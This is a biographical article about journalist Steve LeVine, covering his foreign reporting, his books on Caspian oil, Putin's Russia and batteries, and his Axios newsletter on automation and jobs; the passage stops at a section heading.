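# Steve LeVine: foreign correspondent, author and newsletter editor

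## Reporting from Asia and the former Soviet Union, and two books, 1985 to 2008

Steve LeVine is an American journalist who has written about wars, oil, Russia, automation and batteries over some four decades. He edits The Electric, a newsletter on batteries and the machines they power, which he launched in 2021 at the technology news site The Information. He earned a bachelor's degree from Fresno State University in 1980 and a master's from Columbia University in 1981, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Steve LeVine*. From 1985 to 2003 he was a foreign correspondent in the Philippines, Pakistan and the former Soviet Union. He later wrote on energy and foreign affairs for BusinessWeek, Foreign Policy and the business site Quartz, and named his Foreign Policy blog after his first book. In 2017 he founded the newsletter that became Future at Axios, an American news site. His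 three books are *The Oil and the Glory* (2007), *Putin's Labyrinth* (2008) and *The Powerhouse* (2015), which is about batteries. He also taught energy security to graduate students at Georgetown University for nine years, according to his biography at The Information.

### The postings

LeVine worked from Manila between 1985 and 1988. His published biographies mention the Philippines but don't link the posting to a particular newspaper or magazine. He worked in Pakistan from 1988 to 1991. An author biography from the time of his first book, repeated in a blog post titled *The Oil and the Glory* (2007), says he was then Newsweek's correspondent for Pakistan and Afghanistan. He moved to Central Asia two weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed and covered that region and the Caucasus until 2003.

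The biographies disagree about which publications LeVine worked for during those eleven years and in what role. The 2007 version assigns the whole period to The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times. The Information's biography says he ran a bureau for the Journal, and before that for the Times, the Financial Times and Newsweek. HBO's *Steve LeVine*, a cast page for the network's Axios series, mentions a bureau only at the Journal and describes him as "writing for" the other three. *Steve LeVine*, from the venture capital firm SOSV, likewise describes him as "covering the region" for the Times. A Global Comment review of his first book called him a freelance for all of these papers and The Washington Post.

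In April 1995, The Moscow Times' *U.S. War Reporter Kicked Out Of Russia* described LeVine as a freelancer for Newsweek, the Financial Times and The Washington Post, with offices in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and Tbilisi, Georgia. That July, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Russia refuses to renew American reporter's credentials* still connected him with Newsweek and the Post. So he most likely started at The New York Times after the summer of 1995, and the Journal bureau followed. He was working for the Journal by early 2002.

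### Chechnya and the 1995 expulsion

In December 1994, Russia sent troops into Chechnya, a North Caucasus republic that had declared independence, and LeVine was there within days. John Lloyd, a former Moscow bureau chief of the Financial Times, wrote in the London Review of Books that LeVine survived a shell burst ten yards away and that his driver then deserted him. LeVine spent most of January and February 1995 reporting from Chechnya, and many of his stories covered allegations that Russian forces had committed atrocities against civilians.

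His next big story, "High Stakes", was the cover story of Newsweek's international edition for April 17, 1995. It portrayed Russia, the United States and others as competing for influence over the natural resources of the five Central Asian republics, especially oil. LeVine told Shawn Olson, of the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, that Russia was using its economic and political weight to put a stranglehold on the area. In 2007 he published a book about the same competition.

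About a week after that issue's date, border guards stopped him at Moscow's Vnukovo airport as he arrived from Tbilisi. They confiscated his multiple-entry visa, held him overnight and put him on the next plane back, with a slip of paper in his passport that labeled him "undesirable". The Moscow Times called it the first such case since the end of the Soviet Union. The Moscow Times dated the detention to a Monday evening, which would be April 24, but Olson and the Reporters Committee both give April 26, a Wednesday.

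The Foreign Ministry cited a 1992 agreement among several members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics. The agreement barred Russia from admitting a foreigner whom another signatory had refused. Uzbekistan had declined to renew LeVine's credentials in September 1994, and an Uzbek press officer with a folder of his clippings had told him that his coverage of President Islam Karimov was too negative.

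The timing doesn't fit that account well. The same ministry had renewed LeVine's visa and accreditation only three months before, and he had traveled in and out of Russia for months after the Uzbek refusal. Andrew Nagorski, Newsweek's Moscow bureau chief, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that Georgia and Kazakhstan had since accredited LeVine, though both countries had signed the same agreement. Officials at the airport had given another reason, that he needed a transit visa.

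Lloyd believed Chechnya was the cause, and added that a freelance living outside Russia was easier to keep out than a staff reporter in Moscow. LeVine told The Moscow Times that he "must have struck a raw nerve", but he had a doubt about the Chechnya theory, because Russian journalists were covering the war more critically than Western ones and nobody had acted against them on the same scale. Sergei Grigoriev, a former press director for Mikhail Gorbachev, suspected the Federal Security Service, the successor to the KGB, and speculated that the oil company Lukoil might have paid it to act. He offered no evidence of a payment, and the service denied involvement. The source of the order remained unknown.

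U.S. Ambassador Thomas Pickering appealed to the Russian Foreign Ministry, Secretary of State Warren Christopher raised the case with his counterpart, Andrei Kozyrev, and Robert Kaiser, the Post's managing editor, handed Kozyrev a letter. LeVine told Olson that the embassy had taken a "weak-willed position" because a summit between Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin was due in May. In mid-June Russia refused him even a single-entry visa, and in late July he was still barred. By December he was back in Chechnya, where he and an aide were wounded.

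### The search for Daniel Pearl

In January 2002 kidnappers in Karachi seized Daniel Pearl, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and later murdered him. LeVine and the Journal's foreign editor, John Bussey, reached the city within days. The best evidence of what they did there is a September 2003 memo from Paul Steiger, the paper's managing editor, to his newsroom. Jan Herman (2003) published it in full in *Steiger's Memo*. According to Steiger, the two men spent the following weeks with Pearl's wife, Mariane, debriefing the Pakistani and American investigators on the case.

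Steiger was answering a book by the French writer Bernard-Henri Lévy, who had suggested that Pearl died because he was working on a story about Pakistani help for the nuclear ambitions of North Korea and al Qaeda. Steiger replied that Pearl had been in daily touch with his editors and was seeking an interview with a cleric believed to be the spiritual adviser of Richard Reid, who had tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe. He added that the investigators had turned up no sign of a nuclear story. He based this on debriefings by LeVine and Bussey, who he said had questioned the authorities thoroughly but had "almost surely" not seen everything the Pakistanis found.

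Gary Wilmes plays LeVine in *A Mighty Heart*, the 2007 film about the search, according to Rotten Tomatoes. Steiger told Joe Strupp of Editor & Publisher that the film portrayed the Journal accurately.

### The Oil and the Glory

LeVine's first book, *The Oil and the Glory*, is about the oil and gas fields around the Caspian Sea, which opened to Western companies as the Soviet Union fell apart. Companies were interested because their older fields were growing expensive to work, demand was rising, and few companies wanted to depend on the Middle East alone. Estimates of the Caspian's oil were disputed. The publisher, Penguin Random House, cites thirty billion barrels of proven reserves in its summary of the book. The American government had once published a figure above 100 billion, which an essay from the Middle East Policy Council called inflated and unsubstantiated.

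Tengiz, a field in northwestern Kazakhstan with reserves of some 14 billion barrels, is the book's clearest example of how easily a signed deal could collapse. Susan Sypko retold the episode in a review for the Far Eastern Economic Review. John Browne of British Petroleum signed a protocol to negotiate for the field with Nursultan Nazarbayev, then the leader of Soviet Kazakhstan. Chevron courted Gorbachev instead. Gorbachev saw that giving Tengiz to an American company would help his relations with Washington, and the British deal fell through. Chevron reached its own agreement with Soviet officials in 1990, but Nazarbayev declared it void because he would not accept a deal Moscow had made over Kazakh oil. When the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, Chevron had to start again.

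Whoever won an oil field still had to get the oil out of a landlocked region. In Soviet times, raw materials went north to Russia and came back as finished goods. As long as the export pipelines also ran north to Russia, Moscow could decide how much oil Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan sold and on what terms. A pipeline running west would end that control, so Washington came to want one and Russia did not.

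American officials fought among themselves over this. Strobe Talbott, Clinton's deputy secretary of state, wanted to avoid antagonizing Russia and opposed a pipeline that bypassed its territory. Rosemarie Forsythe and her successor Sheila Heslin, on the staff of the National Security Council, argued for building a pipeline to the Black Sea first and another to the Mediterranean later. They won, though they had to persuade the oil companies, including American ones. Heydar Aliyev, the president of Azerbaijan, took the larger risk in backing the western route because his country bordered Russia.

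The oil could also have gone south through Iran. According to the Middle East Policy Council essay, Washington began granting official visits to the region's presidents when they showed interest in that route, and by November 1997 the pipeline from Baku to Ceyhan, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, had become "the new religion" among its policymakers. LeVine's publisher ranks the finished pipeline among Washington's greatest foreign policy triumphs in at least fifteen years. The two judgments are partly compatible, since the pipeline was built and inflated reserve figures helped win support for it.

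LeVine describes how John Imle of the American company Unocal courted the Taliban to get a gas pipeline built from Turkmenistan through Afghanistan. He writes that Imle and American officials watched with approval as the Taliban extended its control of the country. Unocal gave up on the pipeline after al Qaeda, which the Taliban supported, bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

James Giffen is the most important in the book of the middlemen who worked between the companies and the presidents. He had been selling to the Soviet oil industry since around 1970. In the Harriman Institute's *The Reminiscences of James H. Giffen*, an oral history recorded in 2019, he describes the 1976 sale of a $48 million offshore drilling vessel, which shows what a middleman could do. Because the Soviet Union was short of dollars, Giffen had the hull built in Finland, which had an arrangement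 that let Moscow pay in rubles. Because the Caspian has no outlet to the ocean, he sent the hull in sections by river to a shipyard at Astrakhan. He arrived in independent Kazakhstan in 1992 and became Nazarbayev's chief oil negotiator. His small merchant bank, Mercator, advised the government on selling its oil and gas rights and collected a success fee when certain deals closed.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Kirkus Reviews (2007) called it "a complex story rendered comprehensible" and described Giffen as its "heart-of-darkness antihero". Sypko found it compelling because it departed from the usual comparison with the Great Game, the nineteenth-century rivalry between the British and Russian empires. In LeVine's version, many players compete and none wins for long. The blog post *The Oil and the Glory* praised the vivid detail but found less documentary rigor than in William Taubman's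 biography of Nikita Khrushchev. BusinessWeek named it one of the ten best books of 2007, though this carries slightly less weight because LeVine was the magazine's chief foreign affairs writer by 2008.

### How the Giffen case ended

When the book came out, Giffen was awaiting trial in what was then the largest foreign bribery case in American history. He had been arrested at Kennedy airport in March 2003. Prosecutors alleged that he had taken about $78 million out of what Mobil, Amoco, Texaco and other companies paid for Kazakh oil rights, and moved it into Swiss and other accounts for Nazarbayev, other senior officials and their relatives. They named Nazarbayev as a co-conspirator but did not indict him.

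In August 2010 the case was reduced to two minor guilty pleas. Mercator pleaded guilty to one count under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials, for sending a Kazakh official two snowmobiles. Giffen admitted leaving a Swiss bank account off his 1996 tax return. Both pleas appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Merchant Bank Pleads Guilty to FCPA Violation*. That November Judge William Pauley sentenced Giffen to time served and fined Mercator $32,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Bribe Case Ends for U.S. Cold War Hero* (2010). A former Mobil executive had received the only long prison term in the affair, three years and ten months for tax evasion, in 2003.

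LeVine explained why the case collapsed in Foreign Policy's *Was James Giffen telling the truth?* (2010), published on the day of the sentencing. The prosecutors had a paper trail from a Swiss magistrate showing that Giffen had split payments into small amounts before transferring them, a classic money-laundering method. His lawyers never openly disputed this, but argued that he had followed a sovereign government's orders and had served the Central Intelligence Agency throughout. CIA officers of the period disagreed, saying that Giffen had walked into headquarters voluntarily and talked, which did not make him an asset. But Pauley had ruled that the defense must have the agency's documents. The agency seems to have handed over few or none, so the prosecutors had to drop the main charges.

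At the sentencing Pauley said that he had read classified files that nobody else in the courtroom had seen, and he called Giffen "a significant source of information" to the American government. LeVine wrote that this "seemingly" validated the defense. He was right to hedge, because the judge vouched for Giffen's usefulness to the United States but did not find that the CIA had approved the payments, and no jury ever weighed the Swiss records. The abstract to the Harriman Institute interview is therefore wrong to say that a judge dropped the case after deciding that Giffen "had acted with CIA approval". The result was clearer for Nazarbayev. The Centre for Eastern Studies, a Warsaw research institute, expected in *Kazakhstan* (2010) that it would end speculation that he might face charges himself.

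### Putin's Labyrinth

The second book followed within a year. It tells the story of Russia under Vladimir Putin through the lives and deaths of six people. Penguin Random House describes them as Russians, though one, Paul Klebnikov, was an American of Russian descent. Klebnikov edited the Russian edition of Forbes until gunmen shot him in Moscow in 2004. The six also include Anna Politkovskaya, an investigative reporter murdered in 2006, and Alexander Litvinenko, a former security officer who died of radioactive poisoning in London the same year. LeVine also reconstructs the 2002 siege of a Moscow theater, in which Chechen separatists took about 850 hostages and a botched rescue using gas killed 129 of them.

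LeVine holds Putin responsible for having "created the climate of impunity" in which a killer could expect to get away with it, but does not claim that Putin ordered the killings. His hunch was that nobody at the top needed to approve Politkovskaya's murder, though he thought it reasonable to suspect the security service of some complicity. In his view, the system protects those who belong to it or accept it and leaves everyone else exposed. He traces this to a longer history in which Russian rulers since Ivan the Terrible have put the state above the individual and most Russians have gone along.

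The harshest review came from a former Moscow reporter for Agence France-Presse, in a long essay for the Virginia Quarterly Review. The reviewer was no defender of the Russian secret services, and had left Moscow in 2007 after what looked like an attempt by them at entrapment. The essay describes the book as a "thinly sourced" polemic, based on published accounts and interviews LeVine did in 2007, years after he had left the region. The reviewer also faults him for attributing Putin's popularity to "testosterone" when real incomes had doubled and poverty had halved, and for treating a whole population as callous. LeVine kept his comparison of Putin to Ivan, though he reports that two Russian historians he consulted found his thinking too simplistic and that one was contemptuous of any such comparison.

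Klebnikov is the hardest case for the book because he admired Putin and said so in print, which should have protected him. His family refused to help with the book because they strongly objected to his being placed beside Putin's critics. LeVine answered that Klebnikov fell victim to a Russia "whose nature he never fully grasped". The reviewer found this galling, since Klebnikov had grown up in Russian culture and spoke the language like a native. The murder supports the first part of LeVine's argument, because by 2008 it had led to no conviction, but it counts against the second part, that the system protected those who accepted it.

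Critics agreed more about the reporting than about the thesis. The same essay praises LeVine's eyewitness pages on the first Chechen war, his account of the siege and his reconstruction of the Litvinenko inquiry. Publishers Weekly's review of *Putin's Labyrinth* called the theater chapter "truly chilling" but the book as a whole "uninspired", and complained that LeVine, though an impressive reporter, kept putting himself in the way of a good story. A warmer review in *Now Toronto*, "Putin power play", ranked him among the most astute Russia watchers in the United States.

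## From oil to batteries at Quartz and in The Powerhouse, 2008 to 2017

LeVine settled in Washington in 2008, while he was at BusinessWeek. He then wrote a blog for Foreign Policy, and in 2012 he became Washington correspondent for Quartz, which launched that year. According to a biography from the radio station KCRW, he was also a fellow at the New America Foundation, a think tank. He taught in Georgetown University's security studies program.

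LeVine's interest in global politics connected his work on oil and batteries. He told Worrall in *Ready, Set, Power Up*, a February 2015 National Geographic interview, that energy interested him only for its effect on global politics. His first book had followed governments competing for Caspian oil. Around 2010, he noticed that heads of government in the United States, China, Japan and about a dozen other countries were all promising to dominate the battery or electric car industry. If they were right about the size of the market, oil producers such as Russia would lose income and China would depend less on imported fuel.

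LeVine wanted to watch one team at work, as Tracy Kidder had done with computer engineers in *The Soul of a New Machine*, and he chose Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research center outside Chicago. Getting permission took a year. Jeff Chamberlain, who managed the battery scientists, told Alessio (2015), in *Author provides inside look at ANL's efforts to build a 'super battery'*, that he had feared a dull book would make readers think the field was impossible, "so why fund it?" LeVine mailed him three books, including Kidder's, to show what he had in mind. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 44*, an interview from early 2020, LeVine then visited the lab on and off for two years, staying for whole summers and otherwise from Wednesday to Friday, because he had to be back at Georgetown every Tuesday.

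### How the battery works, and what Argonne had

A lithium-ion battery has two electrodes with an electrolyte between them. Charging moves lithium ions from the positive electrode, the cathode, to the negative one, the anode, which is usually graphite. When the battery powers a device, the ions move back to the cathode through the electrolyte. Electrons can't pass through the electrolyte, so they travel through the outside circuit and power the device. The energy stored is the charge the electrodes can move multiplied by the battery's voltage.

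The cathode usually limits a battery's capacity. In *The mysterious story of the battery startup*, his December 2013 investigation for Quartz, LeVine put the capacity of graphite at about 400 milliamp-hours per gram and that of the standard cathode, lithium cobalt oxide, at around 150. Lithium helps support the cathode's crystal structure, which collapses if too much lithium leaves. Only about half the lithium could safely leave the cobalt cathode, which John Goodenough had invented at Oxford in 1980. That was enough for phones and laptops, but cobalt cost too much for cars.

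Argonne's alternative combined nickel, manganese and cobalt, and the industry calls it NMC. Michael Thackeray and his colleagues built extra lithium and manganese into the crystal, so that 60 or 70% of the lithium could leave before the crystal broke down. NMC was also cheaper and less likely to catch fire. These details come from the long extracts in Energy Skeptic's *Notes from The Powerhouse*. Jeff Dahn, a Canadian battery researcher, had his own version, which 3M patented just after Argonne patented its version. General Motors used NMC, mixed with an older manganese cathode, in the Chevrolet Volt, the plug-in hybrid it launched in 2010.

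About five years after the original invention, Dahn tried charging the material to about 4.8 volts instead of the usual 4.3, and its capacity jumped. Thackeray's colleague Christopher Johnson repeated the experiment at Argonne and reached 250 milliamp-hours per gram, then 280, twice the cobalt cathode's capacity. LeVine calls this high-voltage version NMC 2.0, and it is the "battery to save the world" of his first subtitle. It was still far from matching gasoline, which by his figures delivers 1,600 watt-hours per kilogram after engine losses, compared with about 140 for the lithium-ion batteries of the time.

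### The race and the fading voltage

An early scene in *The Powerhouse* describes a visit to Argonne by Wan Gang, China's minister of science. Chamberlain hoped nobody would mention NMC and was certain that Wan had come to appropriate the lab's work. Japan had sold lithium-ion batteries since 1991, South Korea was close behind, and the Obama administration had put about $2 billion of stimulus money into battery factories.

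The national teams were more international than politicians' speeches implied. Khalil Amine, who was born in Morocco and ran Argonne's most prolific group, employed only Chinese researchers apart from two other Moroccans. He organized their work using methods he had learned in Kyoto, and they tried every possible solution to a problem, even if there were hundreds. LeVine remarks that an American victory "oddly depended on scientists from rival countries". He defends Amine against the charge of bigotry but writes that Amine was hiring by nationality, regardless of the lab's policy.

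Then Young-Il Jang, a researcher at the Massachusetts battery company A123 Systems, found a flaw in NMC 2.0. The high voltage pulled out so much lithium that other atoms shifted to support the crystal, and nickel moved into the places lithium had left. The returning lithium had to go elsewhere, and the voltage dropped a little with each cycle, so a car with such a battery would grow steadily weaker.

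Argonne had missed the falling voltage because its scientists tracked capacity, which stayed stable. Suppose a gram of cathode holds 250 milliamp-hours at an average of 3.6 volts, or 900 milliwatt-hours. If the voltage slips to 3.2, the capacity is still 250 milliamp-hours, but the energy has dropped to 800 milliwatt-hours. Carmakers watch both numbers. By then Argonne had licensed the material to Envia, BASF, GM, LG and Toda. LeVine concludes that it had in effect sold them a faulty invention, to which Chamberlain's answer was "We didn't know about it."

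An Energy Department research project on the fade ran from October 2012 to September 2014, according to *Solid State NMR Studies of Li-Rich NMC Cathodes* (Key, 2014). LeVine returned to the problem in a July 2014 Quartz article, "Can the world's most promising electric-car battery be saved?" Green Car Reports' *Hard Realities of Battery Research* summarized the disagreement he found. Tony Burrell, who ran Argonne's battery department, called the fade a "fundamental property" of the material and said being surprised by it was like being surprised that wood burns. Dahn thought people were exaggerating the problem.

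Both men had a point. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Don't Have Battery Breakthroughs* (2015) reported that manufacturers were already getting more energy out of the material at moderate voltages, without the voltage fade. At full voltage, the fade remained. A team led by the University of California San Diego published an explanation only in 2018, and UC San Diego's *What's causing the voltage fade in Lithium-rich NMC cathode materials?* (2018) described the fade as a problem that still "plagues" these cathodes.

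### Envia

Sujeet Kumar, a materials scientist in California, had chosen Argonne's cathode after reading patents and journal papers while working for a startup called NanoeXa. He left in 2007 to co-found Envia Systems and licensed the same material. With a $4 million grant from ARPA-E, the Energy Department's fund for high-risk research, he paired it with an anode containing silicon. Silicon holds far more lithium than graphite, but it swells to three or four times its size while charging and soon crumbles.

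In February 2012 ARPA-E's director, Arun Majumdar, announced that Envia had set a world record with a cell that stored 378 to 418 watt-hours per kilogram. Ordinary lithium-ion cells that year stored no more than 180, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Touts "Game-Changer" Battery Technology*. Envia expected its cell to power a car for 300 miles at half the cost of existing batteries.

GM signed a contract that November, over the objections of its engineers, who preferred to stay with the Korean supplier LG. Envia was to provide a cathode that would cut the cost of the next Volt's battery by 30%, and complete cells for a 200-mile electric car due in 2016. The cells had to store around 350 watt-hours per kilogram and survive 1,000 charges. GM would pay $2 million a quarter, enough to cover all of Envia's bills. By the end of February 2013, GM's testers had reported that they could not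 reproduce the record.

The reason was in a document that Envia gave LeVine. He had asked for the Navy laboratory evaluation behind the 2012 announcement, and the company sent him a later report from the same laboratory, covering a second cell of the same type. That cell had exceeded 400 watt-hours per kilogram, but only in its first three cycles. It was down to 290 by the 25th cycle, 266 by the 100th and 222 by the 409th, the last one tested. Dahn told LeVine that Envia's announcement was technically truthful, since the cell had reached 400 and had lasted 300 cycles, although it had not stayed at 400 for all 300.

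Envia had also advertised its silicon anode as proprietary, when Kumar had bought the anode material from Shin-Etsu, a Japanese supplier. GM's managers said they didn't care who made it as long as the cell performed, but it never did. In August 2013 GM canceled the contract, though it agreed not to sue and let Envia keep the money already paid.

Atul Kapadia, the chief executive, lost his job the next day and later sued Envia and Kumar for fraud. Kumar's former employer at NanoeXa was already suing over the cathode. Envia denied wrongdoing in both cases. Physics Today's *Startup company faces legal battle over battery design* (2013) shows that MIT Technology Review had reported the lawsuits and the unrepeatable result before LeVine's article appeared. LeVine's main additions were therefore the test curve and the inside history of the GM deal.

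LeVine checked the excuses well. Kumar told him over lunch that the business team had committed him to impossible deadlines, but internal emails showed that Kumar had approved them. Envia's publicists said the record cell had only ever been a proof of concept, but LeVine found a 2012 press release in which Kumar claimed it was more than that. LeVine had weaker evidence for calling GM "credulous" for missing what the test curve showed, because he presumed that GM had seen the curve before signing and had no document to prove it.

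LeVine had been too trusting himself. As he told the Jim Rutt Show, he planned to end the book with two immigrant founders getting rich from a car with a 200-mile range, and he relied on Kumar's weekly accounts of how pleased GM was. Then someone called him at home one night to say that Kumar had been lying to him. Yet at Argonne, the lab where LeVine was spending half his week, the engineer Kevin Gallagher had much earlier dismissed the 2012 announcement as "bullshit" and argued that such a cell would need a cathode too thick to last in a car.

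By 2020 LeVine had concluded that Kumar was not a fraudster, because the numbers on his slides were real and he had expected to keep his promises. That may be a fair judgment about the energy density, but it is harder to defend about the anode, since Kumar knew where he had bought it.

The figure of 400 watt-hours per kilogram still looks high for a car cell. LeVine put most car cells at about 230 in early 2020, close to what Envia's cell stored after 409 cycles. Nickel-based car cells sold in 2025 generally stored between 250 and 300, and the cheaper iron-phosphate cells around 200 or less. Silicon-anode cells above 400 were on sale by then, but mainly for drones and other aircraft.

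### Publication and reviews

With Envia gone, LeVine ended the book on Argonne's successful 2012 bid to host the Energy Department's battery hub, which aimed to make batteries five times more powerful and five times cheaper within five years. In 2020 he criticized the department for spreading the money over too many labs and teams, and said he could point to no result from the hub after about six years.

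Viking published the book in February 2015 as *The Powerhouse: Inside the Invention of a Battery to Save the World*. The subtitle exaggerated, because nobody in the book invents such a battery. The January 2016 paperback had a different subtitle, *America, China, and the Great Battery War*.

Reviewers enjoyed the story. The publisher's page for LeVine's *The Powerhouse* (2015) quotes Joe Nocera of The New York Times calling it "a rollicking good tale" and The Wall Street Journal praising its account of how hard it is to turn laboratory successes into mass-market products. Kirkus Reviews (2014) called it a "readable resource". Mother Jones' *Book Review* (2015) found it revealing but complained that it had gone to press too slowly to cover solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid one. That omission has done the book little harm, since carmakers were still not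 mass-producing cars with fully solid-state batteries ten years later.

In *Materials research, super batteries, and the technopolitics of electric automobility*, the historian Eisler (2017) objects to the idea of a superbattery itself, arguing that materials researchers picked compounds for their reactivity and neglected safety and durability. They treated a battery as a material rather than as one part of a complicated machine, and so kept raising hopes that real cars would not meet. LeVine's reporting supports much of this. He describes scientists who tested an idea in a coin-sized cell, published a paper and moved on without checking whether the idea would make a better battery.

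The Financial Times and McKinsey included *The Powerhouse* on the fifteen-title long list for their 2015 business book prize (Talking Biz News, 2015). Martin Ford won with *Rise of the Robots*, about automation and jobs, a subject LeVine took up two years later.

### The bet on the United States

When Worrall asked who would win the race, LeVine said he didn't know but was "putting my money on the United States", because all the key inventions had been made there. But by his own account, Goodenough had invented the cobalt cathode in England, and Sony in Japan had turned it into a product when the American company Eveready saw no future in lithium-ion batteries.

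The bet has failed so far. In 2025 two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, made more than half of the world's electric car batteries, and most of the other large suppliers were Chinese, South Korean or Japanese. China owes much of its lead to lithium iron phosphate, a cathode from Goodenough's laboratory in Texas that stores less energy than NMC but costs less. An American invention therefore helped decide the race, but the profits went to the companies that learned to manufacture it cheaply. LeVine was still writing years later, in The Electric, about startups whose "aim is to beat China".

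In a Reddit question session in January 2016, archived as *I'm Steve LeVine, I wrote THE POWERHOUSE* (2023), LeVine put the United States well ahead in research but expressed more confidence in China's manufacturing. He wrote that the next few years would be "all about innovation on the factory floor". This was a change from the Envia article, in which he had doubted that Tesla could reach a mass market with off-the-shelf Panasonic cells and had expected GM's 200-mile car in 2018 or later. By the time of the Reddit session, GM had unveiled that car, the Chevrolet Bolt, and it went on sale before the end of 2016 without any breakthrough in chemistry.

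Even so, he underrated the Chinese as carmakers. In early 2020 he expected the contest in the mid-2020s to be between Tesla and the German carmakers. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold more fully electric cars than Tesla.

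## Automation, jobs and AI in the Axios newsletter Future, 2017 to 2019

LeVine moved from Quartz to Axios in the spring of 2017 to write about automation. He told Talking Biz News that the subject was "at least equivalent" to the Soviet collapse and the rise of al Qaeda, both of which he had covered. He planned to start with the science of AI and robots, then move on to lost incomes, the opioid crisis, blighted cities and political turbulence in the United States and Europe.

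Axios (2017) announced the newsletter under the name Future of Work, with Walmart, the country's largest private employer, as launch sponsor. In the first issue, on June 4, LeVine told readers that the newsletter would center on one question: "Is this time different?" (Axios, 2017). After earlier waves of invention, businesses had eventually created enough new jobs to replace the old ones. He asked whether they could do so again, or whether automation was now so broad and fast that much of society would end up "on the dole, on drugs, divorced and aimless".

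The newsletter was still called Future of Work in mid-April 2018, but by June 2 Axios (2018) was advertising it as Future, and it came out twice a week. That August, LeVine introduced two colleagues to readers (Axios, 2018). Kaveh Waddell, just back from a year of reporting in Beirut, would cover AI and robotics, and Erica Pandey, who had been writing about China, would cover e-commerce. From September 3, the newsletter came out five times a week. LeVine usually marked his colleagues' items with their names, and Waddell wrote much of the later reporting on AI research.

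### A transition that could last decades

LeVine argued that even if new jobs eventually came, the people who had lost the old ones might not live to see them. He warned in the first issue that Americans could be "on the front end of a whale of suffering", because working-class incomes had taken six decades to stabilize after the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines.

He was more accurate about the length of that gap than about its dates. He put the Luddites in the 1820s, though their riots began in 1811 and were largely over by 1816, and he had incomes recovering late in the century. His later account for Axios (2019) used figures from Carl Frey, an Oxford researcher on automation, showing that textile workers' wages grew by only 12% between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 46%. That period also lasted six decades, but it began a generation before the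 Luddites and ended decades before the recovery in LeVine's first account. On Frey's dates too, most of the original artisans died before conditions improved.

David Autor, an MIT labor economist, told LeVine in March 2018 that the United States was in another such gap. "Automation is redistributing income from workers to owners," he said in Axios (2018). Labor's share of the economy had held steady for decades, then dropped around the turn of the century. But Autor said he didn't know why, so the parallel with the Luddites was plausible but unproven.

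The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the opposite view in the first issue, saying that the American jobs crisis was a shortage of workers. A year later the official figures seemed to support him. In June 2018 the country had 6.7 million job openings and 6.35 million unemployed people, and 2018 was the first year on record with more openings than job seekers. LeVine replied in Axios (2018) that labor force participation had fallen to 62.7%, so the unemployment count left out millions of working-age people. His answer was weaker than it sounds, because the participation rate covers everyone aged 16 and over, and the retirement of the baby boomers accounts for much of its fall.

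Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, gave the gloomiest forecast in that first issue, in an interview with LeVine's colleague Chris Matthews. The share of men aged 25 to 54 without a job had risen from 5% in 1968 to 15%, and Summers thought it might reach a third by mid-century. The share was about 14% in 2025.

Summers later co-wrote a study with contrary findings. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the mix of American occupations had changed more slowly in recent decades, and that the changes at the end of the nineteenth century were larger than those in any decade of the digital era. These findings fit poorly with a forecast in the June 2018 special edition, to which LeVine contributed. In it, Karen Harris of the consultancy Bain expected automation to displace 2.5 million workers a year, about three times the rate of the 1970s and 1980s.

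### Carl Frey and the 47% estimate

Much of the anxiety went back to a 2013 estimate by Frey and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine learning specialists, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using government data on how much dexterity, originality and social skill each occupation requires. The model scored 702 occupations between 0 and 1, and Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation that scored above 0.7 as high risk.

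The score measures what machines could do in principle. Frey and Osborne suggested a horizon of perhaps a decade or two, but they didn't estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and the price of the machines. Cashiers scored 0.97, which means their work closely resembles work the specialists thought a computer could do. The June 2018 special edition presented this score as a 97% chance of cashiers "losing their job to automation", which is a much stronger claim. LeVine wrote in April 2018 that AI "could swallow" 47% of jobs. By August 2019 he was calling those jobs "vulnerable", which is closer to what Frey and Osborne found.

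LeVine interviewed Frey for the April 18, 2018, issue of Axios. Frey expected "automation anxiety" to turn into organized resistance, this time without riots, because "now people have political rights and can vote against automation". In a draft paper, he had found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where employers had adopted more robots. By his calculation, slower adoption would have swung Michigan, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin to Hillary Clinton. LeVine also cited a Pew survey in which 72% of respondents were worried about automation, and Andrew Yang's presidential campaign on the issue.

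Yang dropped out in February 2020 without winning a state. Over the next few years, unions did more than voters to resist automation. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 partly over AI, and dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck in 2024 partly over automated port machinery.

The same April issue included a reason for patience, which was that manufacturers took more than a century to fully adopt the steam engine after it went into commercial use in 1698. Frey cited Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The newsletter itself had forecast faster change. In December 2018 Axios acknowledged more than a year of "exceedingly pessimistic forecasts" that robots would more likely than not eliminate a large portion of US employment by about 2030.

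LeVine continued to side with the pessimists, writing in July 2019 that they "have a strong case" in an issue devoted to Frey's new book, *The Technology Trap*. Since 1979, 6.6 million Americans had lost middle-income jobs in manufacturing, a third of the sector's total. LeVine wrote that, as it turned out, he had been "watching the future begin" as a young reporter in West Virginia in the 1980s, when the steelworkers of Weirton bought their plant from National Steel in an ill-fated attempt to save their way of life.

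A year later the mood had changed. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2020) looked back on a time when robots and self-driving cars "seemed to be coming fast" and a projection about nearly half of all jobs was everywhere. The clearest early sign of AI's effect on employment later appeared among office workers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported from payroll records that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In the July 2019 issue, Pandey had quoted Brynjolfsson as saying that many people "making six figures are in the bullseye"; he was right about the occupations, but beginners were hurt first.

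### The World Economic Forum's forecast

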